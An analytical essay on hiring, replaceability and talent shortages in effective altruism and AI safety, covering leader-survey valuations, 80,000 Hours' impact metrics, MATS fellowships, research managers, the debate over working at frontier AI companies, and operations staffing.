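The ratio of the first two rows gives a direct estimate of replaceability. About a third of a post's value depends on hiring the first choice (33% for junior posts and 31% for senior ones), and the runner-up would supply the rest. On these figures, successful applicants who count everything they achieve in the job as their own impact overstate that impact about threefold, before allowing for what the runner-up does instead.

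The first choice appears to matter less when judged by the medians. The median ratio between the two answers was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, so for a typical respondent only a fifth to a quarter of the value depended on getting the first choice. The means give a higher share if the people who value their posts most also care most about who fills them. For example, suppose two employers each value a filled post at $100,000 and would lose $20,000 by hiring the runner-up, while a third values it at $1 million and would lose $400,000. The typical share is a fifth, but the average loss is about $147,000 on an average value of $400,000, or 37%. The means are more useful for estimating the total value of many hires, and the medians for guessing what one applicant would add at an ordinary employer.

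Ordinary differences in ability are enough to produce a share of a fifth. Under the applicant model described earlier, with the spread typical of complex jobs, the best of 100 applicants produces about 18% more than the next. If the runner-up produces 100 units and either hire costs 28 units in pay and managers' time, the first choice adds 90 units after costs and the runner-up adds 72. The difference of 18 is a fifth of 90. For the share to reach a third, the costs would have to be 64 units, more than half of what the first choice produces.

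These shares are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, because someone who doubles both answers leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, and several respondents later said they had felt rushed. One of the survey's organisers guessed that if the valuations were misleadingly high, it was more likely because respondents wanted to give an acceptable answer than because they were confused.

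Rethink Priorities also pointed out that the median value of a second-choice junior candidate, $95,000, was close to what a hire might cost, so hiring that person might often not be worthwhile. This follows only if respondents ignored the salary, and the question didn't say whether to subtract it. An organisation that leaves a post empty keeps the salary, so a careful respondent would already have subtracted it, and the second choice would be worth $95,000 on top of their cost.

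### From the value of a recruit to a recruiter's budget

The largest figures in the 2024 survey matter most to funders of recruiting and training. Rethink Priorities inferred that a project bringing in one typical junior employee a year who would not otherwise have joined "would seem to warrant a $2,000,000 annual budget", and that a 10% chance of such a recruit might justify $200,000.

Even if the valuation is right, a funder should pay at most $2 million for the recruit. Paying that much does no more good than leaving the money where it was, and a programme that finds an equally good person for $200,000 is a much better use of it.

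The valuation also assumes that the recruit will find useful work. In a field with far more capable juniors than supervisors, another good junior may take a place that someone else would have filled. The employer then gains at most the difference between two applicants, which the same respondents put at $88,737, or about one twenty-third of $2.04 million. The true value is probably between the two figures, because the displaced person may do something useful elsewhere and the recruit may eventually become one of the supervisors the field lacks. The inference is therefore safer for programmes that recruit people who can already supervise others.

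The choice of value makes a large difference when judging actual spending. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported costs of $10.38 million for 2024. If a typical junior hire is worth $2.04 million, it would break even by adding five such people a year. If the value is $88,737, it would need 117. It knew of 142 people who had found a job or other placement through its job board in 2024, and thought its records might capture only a third of the true number. However, some of them would have found the same job anyway, and many of the jobs were probably not at the kind of organisation in the survey. 80,000 Hours easily adds the equivalent of five junior hires a year, but the placement count doesn't show whether it adds 117.

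*The case for AI safety capacity building work* applies similar reasoning to individual careers. It argues that many of the people larger AI safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining groups that bring others into the field. This follows if one person can bring in several others as good as themselves. The essay's evidence includes career case studies, in which personal contact and encouragement often mattered. These show how people entered the field, but not how many similar people received the same encouragement and did something else.

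### Scoring career changes

Most career changes don't come with a salary offer or a hiring manager who can value them, so 80,000 Hours devised its own units. One was the "donor dollar", which measures a career change by how much a donor would have to spend to achieve an equally valuable outcome. One donor dollar is roughly $1 given to the Long-Term Future Fund.

The main unit was the impact-adjusted significant plan change. A change counted if someone told 80,000 Hours that the organisation had led them to change their career plans and that they expected to have more impact as a result. Staff rated each change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much it raised the person's impact. They interviewed the people who made the most valuable changes, and usually asked donors and relevant organisations for their estimates.

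| Points | Typical case | Revised weight | Number recorded, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to donate part of one's income | 0.7 | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 10 | 133 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher, in large part because of 80,000 Hours | 150 | 20 |
| 1,000 | Similar, but with about ten times the impact | 2,000 | 1 |

80,000 Hours meant a career change rated 100 points to be worth very roughly $1 million to $10 million in donor dollars. *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reports similar answers from the donors and researchers the organisation consulted, who typically valued getting someone into one of these positions one to three years sooner at over $1 million in extra donations. In 2016, 80,000 Hours estimated that each point took £470 and about one week of someone's work, so a 100-point change would have taken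 £47,000 and almost two years of work.

One case shows how hard it is to judge what someone would have done without career advice. A policy adviser in the New Zealand government already wanted to work on existential risk when he asked 80,000 Hours for advice. He went on to a security studies degree at Georgetown University in Washington, and estimated a less than 50% chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise, he would probably have taken a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or stayed in government there, still aiming to work on existential risk. Estimating the gain therefore means comparing two similar careers, neither of which has happened yet.

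About 70% of the points came from changes rated 100 or more, so the yearly totals depended on a few people. The total fell by 23% in 2018, mainly because 80,000 Hours had recorded its only 1,000-point change the year before. Without that change, the total would have risen by 28%. The points also share the problem of several people claiming credit for the same result, which 80,000 Hours acknowledged but hadn't solved.

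80,000 Hours used the points to estimate the value of one more adviser. The adviser would cost about $350,000 a year, including support staff and overheads, and give 900 hours of advice to some 300 promising applicants. If each hour produced 1.9 points, the total would eventually reach about 1,700 points, including eight career changes rated at 100 points each. At over $1 million each, those eight would be worth more than $8 million. 80,000 Hours warned against taking such high returns at face value. Its central estimate was about 1,000 points, with a range from 300 to 3,000.

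Another part of the same notes gives a lower rate for the same period, 1.3 points per hour, and suggests dividing it by two or three to separate the effect of advice from that of the website and other influences. Dividing by three leaves 390 points, equivalent to 2.6 changes rated 100 under the revised weights. The adviser would still be worth the money if each such change were worth more than about $135,000. The case for hiring an adviser was therefore fairly robust, provided that past results were a guide to future ones.

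The case for career advice looks weaker once the advisers' time is counted as a cost. An extra year of advice took about 2.2 years of staff time, and 80,000 Hours considered its largest cost to be the other work its staff could have done. At the 2018 survey medians, a year of a junior hire's time is worth $150,000 and a year of a senior hire's is worth $1 million, which would add between $330,000 and $2.2 million to the cost. Anyone who uses high valuations of people to justify recruiting has to apply them to the recruiters too. 80,000 Hours once estimated its staff costs this way, but stopped because it no longer trusted the survey figures.

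In 2019 it replaced the points with discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, which measure how much extra high-value work a career change leads to, counting later years for less. This measure has similar weaknesses to the points. Staff need hundreds of hours to compile it, the results arrive years late, and raters often disagree. Anyone who doubts that a particular kind of AI work reduces risk would also score many of the changes at zero or below.

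80,000 Hours also adopted a simpler count of people who had taken a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Of these, 266 met the criteria, and staff picked out 19 as the most impressive.

### Asking successful people what helped them

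In 2020, Open Philanthropy ran a survey to learn which programmes had helped people into valuable longtermist careers, so that it could decide what to fund. Its advisers named people they would keep in the field even if it meant giving up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation. Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed the survey, which probably took about three hours. Open Philanthropy then weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50. It described the weights as guesses, and people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher ones.

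To estimate counterfactual effect, Open Philanthropy asked respondents what had raised their expected impact above the "default outcome" for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. Slightly over half of the factors they considered most important had no clear link to effective altruism, and some were as general as a supportive family. Respondents also rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered their impact. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings to points, multiplied them by the respondents' weights and added up the results.

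According to Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few programmes would turn out to have had over 100 times as much impact as the rest. But the best performers got only about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. The rating scale may partly explain the smaller spread, since it limits how much more credit a respondent can give to one influence than to another. The weights also distorted the results. OpenAI did much better with them than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

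As Rose acknowledged, the survey mostly covered success stories. If a programme helped ten people into the field and put off twenty others, the sample might have included the ten but hardly any of the twenty. Respondents also had to judge for themselves how their lives would have gone otherwise. Programmes that reject many applicants could get better evidence by following those they only just turned down.

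Other evaluators build a model of each programme instead. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, estimated how many quality-adjusted years of AI safety research several of its programmes had added. It credited a $65,000 prize competition with 26 years, a $110,000 workshop with 360, and a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference with 150. The cost per research year was therefore $2,500, about $300 and about $35, respectively. The last figure is so low that it more likely reflects an error in the assumptions than a real bargain. The center's companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, says that most of its assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought". Models like these are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for ranking programmes.

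Counting placements requires fewer assumptions. Since 2023, 80,000 Hours has sent employers tailored lists of candidates in 491 searches. By mid-2025, it knew of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. Each search took two to five hours of staff time, so each known placement took roughly 40 to 100 hours. Software built on language models has since cut the staff time for some searches to as little as five minutes, so the service could be worthwhile even if most searches don't lead to a placement.

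Outsiders can check little of this. When a reader asked how 80,000 Hours compared with the standard that funders apply to similar groups, 80,000 Hours replied that much of its impact data contained personal details or came from other people's private analyses. Its evaluations have affected its own spending, though. It spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and the results generally met its expectations. In 2025 it concluded that the advertisements weren't bringing in especially promising people cheaply enough, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

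## Technical AI safety research

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to detect when they don't. Some study the inner workings of models, some test models for dangerous behaviour, and some design controls for models that people don't fully trust. This is the best-known longtermist career. The field is still small relative to the problem, but so many people now want to enter it that one more capable beginner probably adds much less than its size suggests. People who can direct others' research are harder to find.

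### The supply of new researchers

Most newcomers enter through fellowships lasting a few months, such as the one MATS runs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026. That would be more than three times the number of people working in technical AI safety, which the 2025 headcount put at about 600.

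Both fellowship figures are rough. The acceptance rates come from then-unpublished research by the author, who had been in the field for four months. The overview doesn't show how the total was calculated, and people who attended two programmes may have been counted twice. But even half that total would mean more fellows in one year than there were people in the whole technical field in 2025.

The best-known fellowship is less selective than the 3% figure suggests. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and 126 of them, or 5.7%, received offers. Another 63 people whom mentors had considered good enough to rank went on the waiting list. That is one for every two offers, so someone who turns down a place is easy to replace.

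The applicants MATS admits may not be much better than those it narrowly rejects. MATS (2026) found that applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test predicted admission, but in three cohorts they had no relationship with mentors' ratings. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, who are more alike than the applicants were, so the test may still help screen out weak programmers. But among strong candidates, a rejection is poor evidence about ability.

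### How many fellows stay in the field

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also cites a MATS figure that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. The author doubts that the rate is much higher across all fellowships and gives several reasons it could be lower, especially for short or remote ones. With about 120 fellows per cohort and three cohorts a year, MATS would account for around a sixth of the fellows finishing in 2026.

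Even for MATS, the figure is uncertain. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 78% of respondents to a survey of the first four programmes were doing alignment work, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, responded. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS received 123 responses when it surveyed alumni again in 2025. Its analysts warn that people who answer such surveys tend to be the engaged and successful ones, and MATS recommends treating the results as an upper bound.

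People can also work on AI safety without an employer. MATS followed up the 36 people who had continued their research in its spring 2024 extension programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but 33% were doing independent research and only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations. By December 2024, 17% still hadn't found work. Independent researchers may do excellent work, but their numbers aren't evidence that employers want more researchers.

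Some fellowships lead directly to jobs. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, hired more than 40% of the first cohort of its own fellowship. This shows that one large employer uses its fellowship as a long job interview, but we can't tell from the hiring rate how many of those fellows would have found a similar job without it.

### Why employers hire so few beginners

The best evidence about demand comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote the report. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, funders, think tanks and government bodies. Most interviewees led teams or programmes, had founded organisations or managed hiring. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view.

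Its main finding, that too few senior researchers can supervise others, matches the earlier example of ten supervisors and forty juniors. The report traces the effect on hiring in several steps:

1. Senior researchers can't guide all the talented juniors who arrive, even when there is money to hire more.
2. Organisations therefore look for people who need little guidance, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own questions.
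3. A bad hire would waste scarce supervision, so employers want better evidence than a CV, an interview or even a publication can provide. They rely most on having worked with the candidate, or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust.
4. A fellowship gives mentors months in which to observe a candidate, so it becomes one of the main routes to a job.

This account explains why an ordinary academic reference helps so little. One interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". The account also suggests that the shortage sustains itself, because people usually learn to supervise research by first doing research under supervision.

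Fellowships only partly solve the employers' problem, because three months is often too short to distinguish someone who can work independently from someone who does well under close guidance. Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer, while others preferred four-week trials, which would produce less research but could screen four or five times as many people.

Some large organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring, so money for more supervisors wouldn't help there.

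MATS found that the field can't absorb the junior researchers it already has. MATS is funded to train researchers, so it has little reason to invent this finding, and BlueDot Impact heard much the same from its own group of hiring managers. The general finding is believable, but nobody has measured how many more juniors the field could employ with, say, 20 more supervisors.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

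MATS had carried out a similar study in early 2024, with 31 interviews. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues divided researchers into three types, which the later study also used. Few people fit one type perfectly, and experienced researchers often combine types.

| Type | Typical work | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Starts new research agendas by linking theory to experiments | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
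| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly, usually on an existing agenda | Highest at AI companies and at groups with fewer than ten staff | Still high, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, communicates results and supports researchers | Highest at groups with 10 to 30 staff | Growing |

Small organisations wanted few connectors in 2024 because most had formed around one founder's idea and needed people to test it. One interviewee said another "big ideas" person's ideas "would have to be really good". But a commenter on the study objected that asking organisations how many connectors they need is like asking companies how many chief executives they want. A good connector might start a new organisation, and a survey of existing employers can't detect the need for one. By design, the study included little about founders, so its low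 rating for connectors applies only to jobs in other people's organisations.

The rise in demand for connectors is a forecast, and employers may not act on it. A reader of the 2025 study asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 study held up. Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally done so, but he thought the three types were still useful. He said AI companies still wanted iterators, but increasingly ones with exceptional research taste, meaning the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing.

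Connectors also take years to develop, through reading and argument with other researchers, and they produce little at first. Iterators can contribute much sooner, and yams and colleagues thought that iterators with enough experience often do well in connector jobs too. For most beginners who eventually want to set research agendas, running experiments is probably the safer way to start.

That advice may not last, because interviewees expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. AI agents can now write whole features of a program, but someone still has to notice when the design is bad. According to MATS, senior engineers spot the faults and tell the agent how to correct them. Junior engineers more often accept what it produces, and the team later has to rewrite the code. The tools therefore save more time for people who already have good judgement,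 and they take over the tasks that beginners used to learn it from.

If supervising AI agents is easier than supervising people, senior researchers may take on even fewer juniors. But AI's research ability has improved quickly since those interviews, and humans may not keep their advantage in judgement for long. The employers' forecast is more convincing about which work will be automated first than about what will remain valuable.

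### Research managers

The best-supported claim of a talent shortage in technical safety is that research managers are scarce. They work with researchers to plan projects, give them feedback, keep the work moving and handle interpersonal problems. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a "substantial bottleneck". The job requires an understanding of AI safety research, people skills and some management experience. Few people have all three, and most of those who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it.

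This reluctance makes the claim more plausible. But a research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher. 80,000 Hours says project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well, so the role is open to people who would struggle to get a research post.

Much of the evidence for a shortage of research managers comes from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and guided both of its talent studies. 80,000 Hours based its article largely on a conversation with him. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats the claim but acknowledges relying heavily on Kidd and MATS. MATS is a large employer of research managers. In October 2026, its job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), was still inviting applications for future cohorts and asked for two to five years' experience in management, research, governance or mentoring. The continuing search is consistent with a shortage,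 but MATS was also expanding and would have needed more managers anyway.

In a comment on the 2024 study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire. The team expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. It had trouble finding people who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing and were enthusiastic about its agenda.

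One of the study's co-authors replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. If the manager deserves half the credit for the team's output, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 iterators. This assumes that the organisation can find those iterators and couldn't have hired them without the manager. The first assumption looks safe, given the number of fellows. The second is weaker, because many organisations promote managers from within. If an employer would otherwise have moved one of its researchers into the job, the main benefit of hiring an outsider is that the researcher can keep doing research, plus any improvement in management.

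Employers could also reduce the shortage themselves. yams and colleagues noted that people with management skills are plentiful outside AI safety, and that organisations often succeed in hiring them even when they have little background in the field. One co-author predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements if management became a severe obstacle. Google DeepMind had already done something similar by having different people manage staff and lead research. Such changes could take much less time than training a senior researcher.

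Research managers also can't completely replace senior researchers. A good project manager can take over planning and personnel problems, but can't necessarily tell a junior researcher which experiment is worth running. The value of the role therefore depends on how much time supervisors spend on planning and personnel, and on the size of the organisation. In 2024, groups with fewer than ten people usually had little need for amplifiers, and the need became strong at around 20 people.

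### Working inside AI companies

Many technical safety research jobs are at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The main ones are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether anyone should take these jobs.

The dispute became much more public on 9 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly shared the concern, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Public attention to AI risk surged. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attributed part of the surge to company chief executives who then called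 for a slowdown.

A month later, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged safety-minded employees to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejected the companies' argument that they must reach self-improving AI before a less responsible rival does, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. He also said organisations outside the companies lack people. One of these is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer kinds of AI, so he was also recruiting. LawZero had just secured more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

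In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gave a different reason for leaving. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that political support for restraint is unlikely while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. On this view, an outside evaluator can change the incentives that company employees have to work under.

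Benton also said that former colleagues stay because they fear less conscientious people will take their places, though they also fear that by staying they may take part in enormous harm. The first fear is a replaceability argument, which is fairly strong for someone whose judgement affects a release decision and much weaker for someone whose job a similar applicant would do in the same way.

The fullest case for working inside frontier companies predates these events. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains a decision to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It argues that frontier companies are unusually well placed to study the most capable models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry and support good regulation. They could also direct large amounts of AI labour to safety research at the right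 time. Bengio partly agrees, accepting that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

Some safety work can only be done inside AI companies. MATS distinguishes research at these companies from the work of putting safety measures into products. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests might also make it worse at coding or following instructions, so engineers have to balance these effects in the company's own systems, where outsiders can't study the process. This product work is the clearest reason to join a company, but it is also the hardest for a new fellow to get because companies fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ.

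Carlsmith put the chance that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's future in double digits, and said that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but didn't consider that decisive for whether to work there, because a person can do useful work at a harmful organisation. Critics in the comments thought his account of the dangers was a better argument for refusing the job, and one suggested that he work towards an international treaty instead. Carlsmith had answered a similar argument in the post, saying that the world needs safety research as well as restraint, partly because a slowdown is valuable for the research it gives people time to do.

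An example with invented numbers shows why scarcity can't settle this dispute. It compares how much good a safety researcher would do at a company with how much the same person would do at an outside evaluator.

| Job | If company safety work mainly makes AI safer | If it mainly helps companies release models sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at an AI company | +10 | −5 |
| Researcher at an outside evaluator | +3 | +6 |

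On these numbers, the company job is better only for someone at least 61% confident in the first view. If the company's next-best applicant would have had four-fifths of the same effect, while the evaluator's post would have stayed empty, the researcher's own contribution at the company shrinks to +2 or −1, and the evaluator is the better choice on either view. Replaceability changes how much difference a person makes, but it can't turn a harmful job into a useful one. If the second view is right, taking a company job does more harm when the job is hard to fill.

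The same disagreement affects the placement figures. MATS listed three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic who were involved in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. MATS didn't count them as doing safety work, but it did count alumni on companies' safety teams. Someone who agrees with Bengio would regard some of the safety-team placements as losses.

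The effect can also differ between two safety jobs at the same company. On Bengio's view, designing a test that could delay a dangerous release is easier to defend than making a model reliable enough to sell. Carlsmith was wary of justifying a job on the assumption that Anthropic would act against its commercial interests at great cost. A candidate can ask what the team has changed or stopped, and whether employees may publish findings that embarrass the company. Carlsmith negotiated the right to write freely about AI in general, needing company approval only to write about his work there.

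Even people who value safety work at AI companies have a reason to work elsewhere. Carlsmith acknowledged that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about these risks, which could encourage groupthink and leave governments, nonprofits and rival companies short of such people. He joined anyway because he thought his role there suited him better than work anywhere else, but he chose not to publish his reasoning about what he might have achieved in another job.

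## Operations, field-building, leadership and founding organisations

Besides researchers, AI safety organisations need people who can hire and pay staff, run programmes and decide what to do next. Employers often call these people generalists because they hire them for their organising, management or judgement rather than for a research or technical specialty. Advisers have described some of them as scarce since 2018, so it is now possible to check how one claim of shortage turned out.

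### What a good head of operations adds

Operations staff manage budgets, payroll, recruitment, visas, offices and events. According to 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, the best build systems instead of handling each request separately. If colleagues keep asking for access to the same documents, for example, these staff change how the organisation shares documents. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, could reportedly spend more than 95% of their working time on research because the operations team took care of the rest.

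An example with invented numbers shows why one person in operations can make room for several researchers. Suppose a group has eight researchers, each of whom loses a quarter of the week to recruitment, visas and expenses. The director runs all the hiring and has time to add only two people this year. If both are researchers, and they lose the same share of their time, the group will have ten researchers doing the research of 7.5.

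A good head of operations cuts the lost time to 5% and takes over enough of the hiring for the director to add six people. The group then has 14 researchers and produces 13.3 researchers' worth of work, 5.8 more than it would have otherwise. Time saved for the ten researchers it would have had anyway accounts for 2.0 of that gain, and the four extra hires account for 3.8.

Most of the gain depends on money for the extra hires and senior people to supervise them. Many technical safety groups lack supervisors, so a head of operations would add only about 2.0 there. The gain also shrinks if the runner-up for the job would have done most of the same things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that a good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers, but nobody seems to have compared organisations that found one with similar organisations that didn't.

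A team of five can manage with few systems, but 80,000 Hours thinks operations work becomes dramatically more important as an organisation grows from five to 30 people. One manager it consulted valued a good junior operations hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million, though these figures have the same weaknesses as the leader surveys' other dollar estimates.

### Work that outsiders can do

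Many employers distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as running programmes and developing staff. Most field-building is soft operations. An experienced accountant can do the accounts without knowing much about AI, but someone who runs a fellowship has to decide which applicants to admit and which employers to introduce them to. To do that, they need to know what those employers do and which skills they will want next year.

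Organisations can struggle to hire even when a job requires little knowledge of the field. 80,000 Hours found that outsiders fit in most easily when the steps of a job are clear, the job has little influence on the organisation's culture, and the organisation is large and established. But it had also seen several organisations struggle to find a good bookkeeper, even though the steps of bookkeeping are clear.

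For most other operations jobs, 80,000 Hours preferred people who already shared effective altruism's outlook. Its best reason is that operations staff often have to judge priorities, such as how much legal risk to take over a visa. It also thought that people less interested in the movement would leave sooner, partly because hearing colleagues talk about effective altruism all the time can be tiring. An employer could fix that without hiring only enthusiasts. The review drew on 12 people with experience in these roles, who disagreed about how much this fit mattered.

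The dispute resumed in April 2026, when Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that soft operations jobs require real commitment and a good understanding of the field. A commenter who did such work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects replied that a good programme manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks. One of the co-authors answered that newcomers to AI safety can take months, and often never learn enough. The co-author said that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, and that people who don't understand the field well tend to get them wrong.

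They may have had different jobs in mind. Someone who manages a training course's budget and timetable can ask an expert what to teach, but someone who decides whether the course should exist needs to be able to judge the experts' advice. Employers who combine both tasks in one job will find fewer people able to do it.

### How the operations shortage changed

In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article calling operations management one of effective altruism's biggest bottlenecks. The most recent leader survey before then, from 2017, gave this only modest support. Ten leaders said their own organisation would need more operations staff, half as many as wanted generalist researchers. The survey that put operations at the top took place mostly in June 2018, three months after the article. In 80,000 Hours' results, the number of leaders who wanted operations staff for their own organisation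 had doubled to 20. Some of the increase may have come from organisations growing, but the timing fits the suspicion that some leaders were repeating 80,000 Hours' advice.

Job seekers responded too. The operations workshop at one London conference reportedly drew so many people that the organisers had to add a room. In early 2019, the national group EA Norway received a grant for a camp to recruit operations staff, after 80,000 Hours and people working in operations confirmed that hiring was still difficult.

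The organisers then checked whether recruitment was the main problem. They held nine interviews at eight organisations and listed twelve challenges (Chung, Evjen and Ljønes, 2019, *An update on Operations Camp 2019*). They asked 14 operations staff at a workshop to vote on the most pressing ones and collected four more responses online. Documenting routines came first and keeping staff second. Hiring didn't make the top five, so the organisers cancelled the camp.

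This was a useful check, but it doesn't show that operations staff had become easy to find. The voters already worked in operations, so organisations that had failed to hire anyone were probably underrepresented. The list also split recruitment into at least two options, hiring junior staff and reaching outside networks, which may have divided the vote. Chung and colleagues said that recruitment was not much less important than they had thought, only that other problems were more urgent. By January 2020, Evjen and Ljønes had gone further, saying that recruitment wasn't one of the main bottlenecks. Yet operations staff at their London session the previous October had named hiring among their priorities for the next six to twelve months.

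80,000 Hours provided better evidence that the shortage had eased. In a note added to its 2018 article, it said that several recent hiring rounds had succeeded and that fewer jobs were open and competition for them had increased. It gave the article part of the credit. Someone who read the article in 2018 and spent two years preparing would have entered a more competitive job market than the one it described.

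By early 2022, people who hired operations staff disagreed about whether the shortage had returned. A recruiter for fully remote organisations had never noticed one, and was now seeing about ten highly skilled candidates per round, up from two or three in 2018. A recruiter at Open Philanthropy could easily name more than ten organisations that were struggling to hire. Both accounts could be accurate, because a remote employer can choose from many more people than one that wants staff in San Francisco or Oxford. 80,000 Hours also said that funding growth in 2021 and 2022 was increasing the need for operations staff.

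The level of the job may explain more of the disagreement. Someone who had spent two years in operations at an AI research centre rated the need for junior project managers at 5 out of 10 and for chiefs of staff at 9. The 2026 reports show a similar pattern. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds heads of operations and chiefs of staff particularly scarce, based partly on five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals. Employers want experienced people who are committed to the cause, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in it.

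The 2018 claim was probably right at the time but soon went out of date for jobs that a capable newcomer could learn. Publicity can bring in more graduates within a year or two, but they will still lack ten years of management experience. A job seeker who hears that operations staff are scarce should therefore ask which jobs employers can't fill.

### Why experienced operations staff remain scarce

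Some people who entered operations around 2018 should now have enough experience for senior jobs. Such candidates may be scarce partly because the best ones leave operations for other work. Tara Mac Aulay, for example, joined CEA as head of operations and became its chief executive. 80,000 Hours presents such promotions as a benefit of starting in operations, which they are for the individual. It adds that moving from operations into research doesn't normally work.

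Other operations staff may leave because of how colleagues treat them. In *Some problems in operations at EA orgs*, which collects the views of a dozen operations staff, contributors describe an assumption that their time is worth less than other people's. They wanted to be invited to decision-making meetings and to be able to refuse requests. A dozen people are too few to show how common the problem is, but their complaints are consistent with the 2019 vote, in which keeping staff ranked far above hiring them.

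Higher pay would be an obvious remedy for the shortage of operations staff. 80,000 Hours argued that they should probably earn more than equally skilled colleagues in other roles, because their work brings less recognition and their jobs are hard to fill. University research centres often couldn't offer this because the university set the pay scale. Independent nonprofits have more freedom to set salaries, so a long-running shortage there is partly a result of what they choose to pay.

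### Training programmes that favour researchers

People in AI safety have argued since at least 2025 that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. They say most people in the field agree that research isn't its most neglected career, yet almost all entry programmes are for researchers.

According to Topaz and colleagues, about 20 fellowships are expected to have 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, while seven programmes for other kinds of work have about 300 fellows. Two of the seven help people start organisations, two prepare them for government policy work, and the others cover journalism, communications and running university groups. None is mainly for operations staff. Topaz and colleagues estimate that the existing routes lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

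Research fellows outnumber all other fellows by seven or eight to one, but the current AI safety workforce is at least as uneven. The same source estimates that a few thousand people do research in the field and a few hundred do non-research work. Vacancies are a better comparison, and they are less skewed towards research. On the 80,000 Hours job board, postings that call for research outnumber those that call for operations by a little over two to one.

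The imbalance also affects who can prove themselves. A research fellow leaves with a project and a mentor's recommendation, while someone who wants to run programmes usually has to lead a student group and hope an employer notices. Topaz and colleagues say that research fellowships rarely produce generalists and are better at turning undecided people into researchers.

### Hundreds of applicants, few of them qualified

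Topaz and colleagues report that a non-research opening may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements: general competence, strong commitment to the mission, and more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides. Research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants. Topaz and colleagues base these claims on their own hiring, conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and anecdotes from organisations they know. Their research examples come mainly from research nonprofits and think tanks, while many of their non-research examples come from field-building groups, so some of the difference may be due to the type of employer rather than the type of role.

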